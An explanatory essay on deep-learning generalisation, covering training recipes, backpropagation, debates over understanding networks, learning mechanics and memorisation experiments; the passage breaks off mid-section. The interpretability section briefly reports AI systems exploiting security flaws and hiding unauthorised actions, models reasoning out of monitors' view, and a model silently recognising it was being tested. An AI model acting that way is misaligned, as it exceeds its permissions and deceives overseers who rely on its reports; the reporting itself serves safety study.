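# Why neural networks generalise: what the training recipe explains and what it does not

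## How an image classifier is built, trained and tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Trained networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and write software, and they do this on inputs that were not among their examples. Researchers call this ability generalisation. There are several partial explanations for it, and all of them depend on details of how people build and train networks.

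Image classification means assigning a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Programmers can write down the steps for sorting a list of numbers, but there is no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat, as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) point out in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*. When the camera moves, every pixel changes. So engineers collect labelled pictures and use them to train a classifier. The main example here is ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network from a family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced at Microsoft Research in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It is old for the field, but simple enough to follow from start to finish.

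### From a photograph to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50*, a widely used software version of the network, describes how these numbers are prepared. The software resizes the photograph, cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre, rescales every value to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed average for that colour and divides by a fixed spread. A red value of 200 becomes 0.784 after rescaling and about 1.31 after the last two steps. The network's only input is the resulting block of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3).

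The network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without ReLU or a similar function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

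The first layer of ResNet-50 turns the photograph into a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 activations at each. Later layers shrink the grid in stages to 7 by 7, while the number of activations at each position grows to 2,048. The network averages each of the 2,048 activations over the 49 positions, and the last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these averages, one for each class. These sums are the class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

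Li and colleagues compute class scores for a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a bias of 1.1, which gives a score of −96.8. A different row of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9. If the picture shows a cat, these weights are bad and training has to change them.

### The loss, the gradient and one step of training

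Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a classifier, the first step in calculating it is to turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In the lecture's example, a cat picture gets a score of 3.2 for "cat" and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and almost zero. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −ln 0.13 = 2.04. It would be zero if the network gave "cat" a probability of 1. An untrained network with a thousand classes gives them roughly equal probabilities, so its loss starts near ln 1000, or 6.9. The loss on a whole dataset is the average over its examples.

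The next step is to find which way to move each weight. *Regularization and Optimization* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) shows the most direct method, which is to add 0.0001 to one weight and leave the others alone. In its example, this changes the loss from 1.25347 to 1.25322. The slope for that weight is the change in loss divided by the change in weight, which is −2.5, so increasing the weight lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. It then repeats the procedure.

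Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass, whereas nudging the weights one at a time would take millions of runs of a large network for a single step. It uses the chain rule of calculus, under which the slope of a sequence of operations is the product of their individual slopes. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) describes how each operation multiplies the slope arriving from the output side by its own local slope and passes the product back towards the input, which requires no other information about the rest of the network.

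For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, with weights w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 1.0 and no bias. It uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), instead of ReLU, which converts the weighted sum of its inputs, z, into a probability p between 0 and 1. The correct answer for this example is 1.

- Forward: z = (−0.5 × 0.8) + (1.0 × 0.2) = −0.2. The sigmoid gives p = 0.450, and the loss is −ln 0.450 = 0.798.
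- Backward: the slope of the loss with respect to p is −1/p = −2.221. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p) = 0.2475. The slope of z with respect to each weight is that weight's input, 0.8 or 0.2. Multiplying along the chain gives −0.440 for w₁ and −0.110 for w₂.
- Update, with a learning rate of 1: w₁ becomes −0.5 + 0.440 = −0.060, and w₂ becomes 1.0 + 0.110 = 1.110.
- Forward again: z = 0.174, p = 0.543, and the loss is 0.610.

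The first weight changed four times as much as the second because its input was four times as large. The correct answer now has a probability above one half.

Training ResNet-50 means repeating a step that updates all its weights at once. Computing the loss on every image before each step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. He and colleagues used batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten whenever the error stopped falling. They also used momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps. Training ran for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the training images. On each pass, the software varied the images by cropping them at random, flipping some left to right and altering the colours slightly.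 The architecture, the loss function, the update rule and this handling of the data together make up the training recipe.

### Convolutions, transformers and language models

A convolution is a layer in which many neurons share one small set of weights. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights that slides across a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. At each position, the filter multiplies the 75 numbers beneath it by its weights, then adds up the products and a bias. The results form a grid of 28 by 28 activations. The filter needs only 75 weights and one bias, whereas giving each of the 784 activations its own weight for every number in the image would take about 2.4 million weights. Sharing weights also makes the filter respond in the same way to a pattern wherever it appears in the image. Nearly all the layers of ResNet-50 are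 convolutions, and the first has 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights.

A transformer is an architecture that works on a list of vectors (rows of numbers) and relies on an operation called attention, which lets each vector collect information from the others. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares each vector's query with all the keys, turns the matches into fractions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Shen (2026), in the MIT lecture *Transformers*, likens this to a "soft" dictionary look-up. An English–French dictionary with entries only for apple, banana and lemon returns nothing for "orange", while a soft look-up returns a blend that favours the closest entries. A transformer needs an image as a list of vectors, which is usually made by cutting the picture into square patches and flattening each one, as Purdue University's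 *Vision Transformer (ViT)* shows. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have taken over since.

Language models, most of which are transformers, learn a different task by the same loop. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number. At every position in the text, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Because the text already contains that token, nobody has to label the data. Backpropagation and the weight update work as before. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a program from February 2026, fits all of this into 200 lines of plain Python, including the dataset, the architecture and the training loop. Its network has 4,192 weights, according to *microgpt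 demystifying llms*, and large models use the same core loop with hundreds of billions.

### Training error and test error

A classifier's accuracy on its training examples is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. A program that stores every training picture and gives any new picture the label of the most similar stored one makes no mistakes on its training data. Li and colleagues describe this program, called the nearest-neighbour classifier, and add that nobody uses it with pixel-by-pixel comparison, because pixel differences are a poor measure of what pictures show. Practitioners therefore divide their examples into separate sets. Training uses the training set to adjust the weights. The test set is held back and plays no part in setting the weights or in any other choice. Practitioners often also hold back a validation set for comparing learning rates and other settings, so that the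 test set stays unused until the end.

ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The commonly used version covers 1,000 classes and has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of test examples that it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Comparing the two errors helps diagnose why a network does badly. He and colleagues trained two plain convolutional networks, one with 18 layers and one with 34, and the deeper one did worse on validation images, with an error of 28.54% against 27.94%. The deeper network also had the higher training error throughout training, so the result was not due to overfitting, in which a network fits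 its training examples more closely and does worse on others. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and letting the rest pass their inputs on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

To fix this, ResNet adds a shortcut every few layers. The shortcut adds a block's input to its output, so the layers in between only have to compute the difference, or residual, which gives ResNet its name. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had an error of 25.03% and the 18-layer one had 27.88%. The shortcuts added no weights but changed which solutions training could reach.

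Regularisation means additions to the recipe that aim to lower test error rather than training error. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With the settings of He and colleagues, a plain gradient step shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000. Together, such choices can raise accuracy by several percentage points. PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for the same ResNet-50 architecture. The set from a recipe close to the original classifies 76.13% of held-out images correctly, and the set from a newer recipe classifies 80.86% correctly.

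### More weights than the data require

A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights, about 20 for every training image. A label is one choice out of 1,000, which takes about ten bits, so all the training labels would fit into roughly 1.6 megabytes, while the file of ResNet-50's weights takes up 97.8 megabytes. These counts leave ample room for an exact fit, but only experiments can show whether gradient descent can reach one. When an overparameterised network can fit its training data exactly, a great many settings of its weights do so, and these settings can give different labels to a photograph outside the training set. Something in the recipe or the data has to favour some settings over others. A learning method's tendency to favour some settings in this way is called its inductive bias.

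Anyone with the code and the data can check each multiplication that turned a random ResNet-50 into a working one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training. They say training is hard to understand, even though the equations are known, because millions of weights change together and affect one another.

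Such a check would find arithmetic, in which even the names of the classes play no part. Each training image is labelled with a whole number, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* imports the list of names from a separate file, for human readers. If someone shuffled the names in that file, training would produce exactly the same weights. The trained network may well compute features, such as a curve or a patch of fur, in circuits of connected neurons, but no programmer put them there, and the training steps do not refer to cats, wheels or fur.

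## What the training recipe explains and what it leaves unexplained

Someone who asks why ResNet-50 works may want to know how engineers made it, which the code, training settings and training images fully explain. They may instead want to know what the network has learned: which properties of a photograph it uses, and how it gets from 150,528 numbers to a high score for "cat". Or they may want to know why training produced these weights rather than other weights that would fit the training images equally well but do worse on new ones.

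Knowing how some programs are built is enough to tell what they contain and why. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, is built to store its training pictures, so no other outcome is possible. But an engineer can train a neural network such as ResNet-50 without being able to name any feature it uses. And a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to wheels still does not know why training produced a wheel detector rather than a store of individual pictures.

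The training recipe and the data determine a network's weights, so rerunning the same code on the same images, with the same random numbers and order of arithmetic, produces the same weights. But being able to reproduce the weights doesn't explain why the network generalises. The same code will also fit a network to randomly assigned labels, and that network can be reproduced just as exactly, even though it is useless on new images. An explanation of generalisation has to identify what differs between the two cases.

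### The argument from compressibility

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand the training recipe far better than they understand the network it produces, and that this may never change. They reason that understanding requires a compact description. The recipe has one because its code is short, but the network consists of a large set of weights, and they argue that a network able to cope with a complicated world cannot be described compactly.

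Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students on an ordinary deep learning course come to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and researchers can inspect all of them, so in one sense they have a complete description of it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the multiplications.

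They argue that understanding requires a compact description because people can work with one. The training recipe fits on a few pages, so an engineer can change one part of it and apply the result to a new problem. They accept that somebody may one day find a way to reason about systems with no short description, but they know of no case so far.

They also propose a test of whether people understand trained networks. If people did, they would have a language for describing the networks at a level between a list of weights and the statement "it recognises cats", and programmers could use that language to write an image recogniser without any training. Nobody can do this for ImageNet. Simon and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about theory, make a similar point by inviting the reader to write down a function that separates dogs from cats by their pixel values. They say researchers invented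 deep learning because this is so difficult.

Being able to write a network by hand is a strict test of understanding. A person could understand much about a network and still fail, just as a doctor can understand a good deal about kidneys without being able to build one. The test is not impossible, though, since researchers have worked out both what some very small networks learn and why they learn it.

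Lillicrap and Kording use two games to show what they mean by compactness. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, will never lose. Nobody has a list like this for Go, which has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games. Counting only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, still gives 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. If each piece of advice ruled out half of the remaining games, it would take more than 5,300 pieces to get down to a single game. Any short list of rules for Go also leaves out a great deal that would improve a player's results. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, mostly without success.

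A game can have a simple winning strategy even if the number of possible games is enormous. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough heaps, the number of possible games is enormous, yet one line of arithmetic on the heap sizes finds a winning move whenever there is one. A short program could also play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to run. Lillicrap and Kording therefore claim only that there is no known compact way to judge a Go position without a search. Their evidence is that people have looked for one and failed, which is not a proof. They also say that meaningful understanding of trained networks in general may turn out to be impossible, and that researchers might start looking for ways to prove this.

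Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from a general principle, so people have to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, by an estimate that Lillicrap and Kording cite, and know many such facts about each. They also seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that does as well as people across the same range of tasks has to hold comparable knowledge somewhere. Short models do work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves.

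Work on shrinking networks gives some support to this step. One method, distillation, trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. With the methods of 2019, researchers could not readily get an ImageNet classifier below about 100,000 weights, roughly one for every 256 in ResNet-50. Much of the original network is therefore dispensable, but 100,000 weights are still far too many for anyone to read. Lillicrap and Kording add that people cannot read even the compressed networks that recognise handwritten digits. These results reflect the methods of the time and do not set a lower limit on how short a description could be.

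### Weights without the recipe, and the recipe without the data

Suppose an engineer has the trained weights of ResNet-50 and the code that runs it, but has never heard of training. The engineer can immediately sort photographs into the network's 1,000 classes, but to add another class or switch from photographs to X-rays, they would have to set weights by hand or reinvent gradient descent. Lillicrap and Kording, who briefly mention a similar case, conclude that the training recipe is much more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change the system.

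That seems right for building new networks, but the engineer could still learn a good deal about this one by switching off neurons one at a time, searching for the pictures that activate each neuron most strongly, or looking for small changes to a picture that fool the network. None of these methods requires knowing how the weights came about. Lillicrap and Kording knew of them, and replied that nobody familiar with them would claim a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2, landmark systems for images, Go and text. That was a judgement about the results up to 2019, and the thought experiment gives it no further support.

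Suppose a second engineer has the whole recipe but no images. This engineer can build a ResNet-50 with random weights and explain every line of the code. But if the training images were photographs of 1,000 kinds of fabric instead of ImageNet, the same recipe would produce a network that recognises weaves. So the second engineer cannot say what a trained network will have learned or whether it will do well on new pictures, because both depend partly on the images.

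Sending an engineer the ImageNet training images would give the engineer's computer data to process but would do less for the engineer's understanding. Cropped to the network's input size and stored at one byte per number, the images take up about 193 gigabytes. Lillicrap and Kording point out that one person could read the contents of the images and their labels aloud to another, who would still not grasp them as a whole. They therefore divide a trained network into data, which people cannot communicate to each other, and communicable principles, which are the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule.

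They are mainly interested in the brain, and they apply the same division to it. Human DNA holds at most six billion bits, much of it redundant, so biologists may be able to describe the brain's anatomy and learning rules even if nobody can ever describe what a particular person has learned. They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. This may be good advice, but it leaves anyone interested in a particular network without an account of what that network has learned.

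### Whether understanding has to be compact

In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short reply published three months later, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) imagine a network with 1,000 weights that takes 10,000 lines of code to define. People would still understand the code better than the weights, even though the code is longer. If so, something other than shortness makes code clear.

One view is that code is clear because people can trace what each part does at every level. A programmer who finds a mistake in a program can say what it affects and why it is a mistake, but someone who chooses a poor architecture often cannot. For example, nobody could have told from the code alone that the deeper of the plain networks He and colleagues trained would do worse. On this view, people do not fully understand even the recipe, because they cannot predict what a change to it will do.

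Ierusalem and Senin hold that a description gives understanding only if it covers a system at every level, leaves nothing surprising between one level and the next, and survives new facts, a standard few sciences would meet. Someone who understood networks in this sense could be told that the best model for a task has 100 layers and reply that 101 would be better. But their example of the long program weakens the case for compactness. Nobody holds a whole encyclopaedia in mind, yet anyone can look up balloons and follow the entry. A network might also be readable one part at a time if its knowledge came in separable parts. Lillicrap and Kording leave room for this when they list strong modularity among the things that might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

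Philosophers of science disagree about whether explanation requires understanding. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, sets out the main positions. The paper is about networks as models of the brain, but its distinctions also apply to networks studied for their own sake. Many explanations in neuroscience are causal and mechanistic, meaning they show how something comes about or how it works. Some philosophers accept explanations that instead identify the constraints on a system, or place it in a broad class of systems that behave alike. Some hold that a model can explain something even when people barely understand the model. Others tie explanation to understanding, and would accept an inaccurate toy model that gives real insight.

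A complete record of ResNet-50's multiplications is an accurate causal account of how a photograph gets its "cat" score. A philosopher who separates explanation from understanding may accept that record as a sufficient explanation. Lillicrap and Kording want an account that people can grasp and use, and by that standard the record explains very little. The two sides can disagree about this while agreeing on every fact about the network.

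Colaço and colleagues also use the philosopher Emily Sullivan's distinction between understanding a model and understanding how the model relates to the things it represents. Research that makes networks more transparent may help someone who does not understand the inner workings of an image classifier. Someone who does not see how those workings correspond to cats and wheels in the world has more to gain, according to Colaço and colleagues, from research on generalisation, which studies how features of the world lead to successful predictions. They add that intelligibility comes in degrees and depends on the audience. Scientists who work with networks every day find them less mysterious than outsiders do, and an idea that one generation finds unintelligible can become ordinary science for the next, so the failures of 2019 may not be permanent.

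### Learning mechanics

Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict a lot about it. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, to take the same form. They see the obstacle to such a theory as the number of parts to follow, since nothing about the training process is hidden.

A theory of this kind would describe averages and totals, such as the loss, rather than what each weight does. Simon and colleagues want it to start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that simple experiments can check. They also want it to cover the training process, the network's internal activity and its final weights together, though not in full detail. They compare a fully detailed theory to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use. They expect the theory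 to fail for many small or hand-crafted networks, and consider that acceptable in exchange for a simple account of the networks people use.

One example is the learning rate. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as a network becomes wider, with more neurons in each layer, so a setting that works on a small model is wrong for a large one. Theorists write the learning rate as η = η₀ × widthᶜ, which separates a constant, η₀, from the effect of width, and they work out which values of the exponent c still give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. If training neither explodes nor stalls, the features inside the network either stay frozen during training or change. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, chooses the exponents so that the features change.

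In experiments with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under μP. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one, which is a practical success for theory. However, Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain how well the method works at ordinary sizes. The result is also about how to train a network and does not explain what any of its features represent.

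Scaling laws are another example. The loss of large models falls as a power of the number of weights and the amounts of data and computation. Researchers can measure the exponents, but no theory can yet predict them reliably in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

Lillicrap and Kording rejected the comparison between brains and gases. The atoms in a gas are all alike, so swapping two of them changes nothing, and an atom soon loses any trace of its past. Each brain cell, by contrast, may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They also argued that no compact description could do the brain's job, because that job depends on facts about the world that nobody can state compactly.

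The point about uniqueness is weaker for artificial networks. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Before training, all the neurons in a layer usually have weights from the same random distribution, so theorists of very wide networks describe them as a population and ignore which neuron is which. After training, though, one neuron may respond to curves and another to fur, and an average over the layer would miss the difference.

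The argument about doing the job is stronger, but it does not count against what Simon and colleagues propose. A formula for a classifier's average error does not have to recognise cats, just as a formula for the pressure of a gas does not have to behave like a gas. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Such a theory could explain why training favours solutions that generalise without explaining how a network recognises a particular cat. Ierusalem and Senin object to the comparison with gases for another reason. They say that statistical physics covers so few facts about a gas that a similar description of the brain would amount to not studying neural networks at all.

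Simon and colleagues also reply to several general doubts about their programme, including the objection that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding it. They answer that modern networks are recent and easy to experiment on, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying but not evidence of success. Results like μP support the programme better.

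Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that large language models are too complicated for any theory built from first principles by saying that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Another objection is that people need a theory of data more than a theory of networks, and they think people need both. This concession matters because Lillicrap and Kording's argument relies on the complexity of the world. Simon and colleagues are betting that natural data has regularities that a theory can capture, and that networks depend mainly on those regularities. They list describing natural data as an open problem.

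Another objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, and they predict that in the near term breakthroughs will probably come from human scientists working with AI. They also argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, even if AI systems discover it.

### Efforts to read trained networks

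Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the features and circuits inside trained networks and work out what they do. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology and their own programme to physics. So far it is mostly qualitative and relies on human judgement. Many researchers in the field assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, that features and circuits occupy identifiable parts of the network, that each is active on only a small share of inputs, and that complicated computations are combinations of simpler ones. Nobody has yet derived these assumptions from how training works, and the field has no agreed mathematical definition of a feature.

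For several years, some researchers hoped to explain whole networks in this way. Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly (Smith and seven colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

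Lindsey attributes the change to urgency as well as difficulty. Claude and other AI systems have exploited security flaws in real systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The change shows that two leading teams no longer expect full understanding soon enough to depend on it, but since urgency was part of the reason, it is poor evidence that full understanding is impossible.

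Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary language has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. One learns to turn a vector of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, so a description has to carry information about the activations to earn a high reward.

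In three Claude models, the descriptions of activations became more informative during training and began to include details such as a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm their findings. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a description of what some activations represent does not explain how the network computed them or help anyone write the network by hand. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

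Some researchers are still optimistic about reading networks directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons. Even a complete reading would not explain why training produced those neurons. Simon and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have generally put more effort into describing the mechanisms in trained networks than into explaining how those mechanisms form. They hope a theory of training will explain how the parts researchers find came to be there, as evolution did for biology.

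## Memorising and generalising

### A lookup table

A lookup table is a stricter version of the nearest-neighbour classifier. It returns a stored label only if an image matches a training image exactly, and picks a class at random if even one pixel differs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A lookup table would label every training image correctly but get about 90% of the test images wrong.

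A learning method generalises to the extent that it does well on new examples. It has memorised a training example if it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. The lookup table memorises everything and does not generalise. A method can also memorise training examples and still do well on new ones, because the two definitions concern different examples. A small generalisation gap is not enough to show that a method generalises, since a program that guesses at random has no gap but does equally badly on training and new examples.

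Even lookup tables can generalise when combined. The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* describes a network made of layers of lookup tables that generalised on a simple task with handwritten digits. According to the survey, the network would probably not work on harder tasks.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary networks can behave like the lookup table. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they gave every CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and it kept that label throughout training. No rule connects such labels to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The images, architecture and training settings were the same as for the true labels. The table shows the results without weight decay or random cropping.

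| Network | Weights | True labels, training accuracy | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolutions | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

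Random guessing would get 10% of the test images right. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network trained with true labels reached 99.53% accuracy on the training images and 59.80% on held-out ones. With random labels, it still reached 95.20% on the training images but only 0.11% on the held-out ones, where chance is 0.1%. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted labels for images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, they fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

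Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons can store any set of labels. Their construction computes a weighted sum of each image's pixels, using weights that give every training image a different number. It then sorts the images by this number and gives each image its own neuron, which switches on just below that image's number and stays on for all higher ones. The first image activates only its own neuron, so a suitable output weight on that neuron produces the right label. The second image activates the first two neurons, and the second neuron's output weight corrects any error left by the first. Each later image activates one more neuron, whose output weight corrects the remaining error. For n images of d numbers each, the network needs 2n + d weights. For ImageNet at ResNet-50's input size, that is about 2.7 million, roughly a tenth of the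 weights in ResNet-50.

The networks that scored 85.75% and 9.78% came from the same recipe, so the recipe alone cannot explain the difference between them. Only the labels changed, so an explanation must include how the labels relate to the images and how training uses that relation.

The recipe still matters. The three networks in the table were trained on the same data with different recipes. With true labels, all three fitted their training images perfectly, but their test accuracies ranged from 52% to 86%.

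The experiment was a problem for the standard theory of the time, which limits the generalisation gap by measuring how many different labellings a class of functions can fit. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best function in the class at matching random labels of +1 and −1:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here the σᵢ are the random labels, h(xᵢ) is a function's output for image i, and E is the average over random labellings. For networks that can fit any labelling, R is about 1, its largest possible value for outputs of +1 and −1. The theory then allows a gap of any size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the reply that training might in effect restrict networks to a simple class of functions. The gap would then be small for random labels too. Since nothing can predict random labels on new images, the training error would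 have to be high, but it was close to zero.

Regularisation does not solve the problem either. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's activations at each training step. With both dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels. With true labels, regularisation and random changes to the training images together raised test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 77.84%. But the network was already generalising without these aids, since 59.80% is the share it got right among 1,000 classes.

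Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more and more as training went on, even as they became more confident. They would have agreed if they had all used the label of the closest training image, by some shared measure of closeness. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images, so their answers depended much less on the starting weights.

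Even so, memorising is not quite like adding separate entries to a table. Attri and Guth found that a network needed to see each example fewer times as the training set grew, even when the labels were random. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to a + b/n, where n is the number of examples. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000, which gives roughly 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. They do not know why this happens, and earlier experiments that replaced images with noise found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on the set-up. Networks can also learn something about the images themselves from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training sometimes helps a network learn a later task and sometimes hinders it.

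### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that networks able to memorise all their training data do not do so when the labels are true. They trained a network for a single pass through its data, repeated this from 100 different random starts, and counted how often each of 1,000 examples was misclassified. With real data, the networks got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, all the examples were about equally hard, and the differences were due to chance. Real examples should also be equally hard for a method that stores them one by one. The easy ones presumably share patterns with many others.

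They then mixed the two cases by randomly labelling 20% to 80% of the training images. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell. The network first learned patterns that hold across many images, then fitted the random labels at some cost to those patterns.

During the later stage, the network's function also became more complicated. Arpit and colleagues measured this complexity as the share of images whose predicted class would flip after a change too small for a person to notice. This share was higher for networks trained on noise and rose sharply as a network moved from fitting real labels to fitting random ones. They also found that dropout could greatly slow the fitting of random labels while hardly affecting accuracy on real data, which suggests that the two kinds of learning can be partly separated.

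*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) confirmed the order with wrong labels on 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The largest network fitted only the correctly labelled images in the first 100 passes and the wrongly labelled ones over the next several thousand. As it fitted the wrongly labelled images, its activations for the two groups moved apart, especially in the layers nearest the output. Its activations for correctly classified test images stayed close to those for the correctly labelled training images. A network can therefore memorise thousands of wrongly labelled images while processing ordinary images differently.

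These experiments show the order in which networks learn but do not fully explain it. Arpit and colleagues say it is unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise on real data. They conclude that how much a network memorises depends on the data as well as on the architecture and the update rule.

### When memorising helps

Wrong labels and pure noise are useless to memorise, but rare examples may be different. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a formal definition. For a training method A, a training set S and an example i with image xᵢ and label yᵢ:

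mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without i]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose the example is a photograph of a bobsled lying on its side. If 96 of 100 networks trained with the photograph label it correctly, and 11 of 100 trained without it do, its score is 0.96 − 0.11 = 0.85. A photograph of an ordinary bobsled on a track might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because the network can learn to recognise it from the other bobsleds in the training set.

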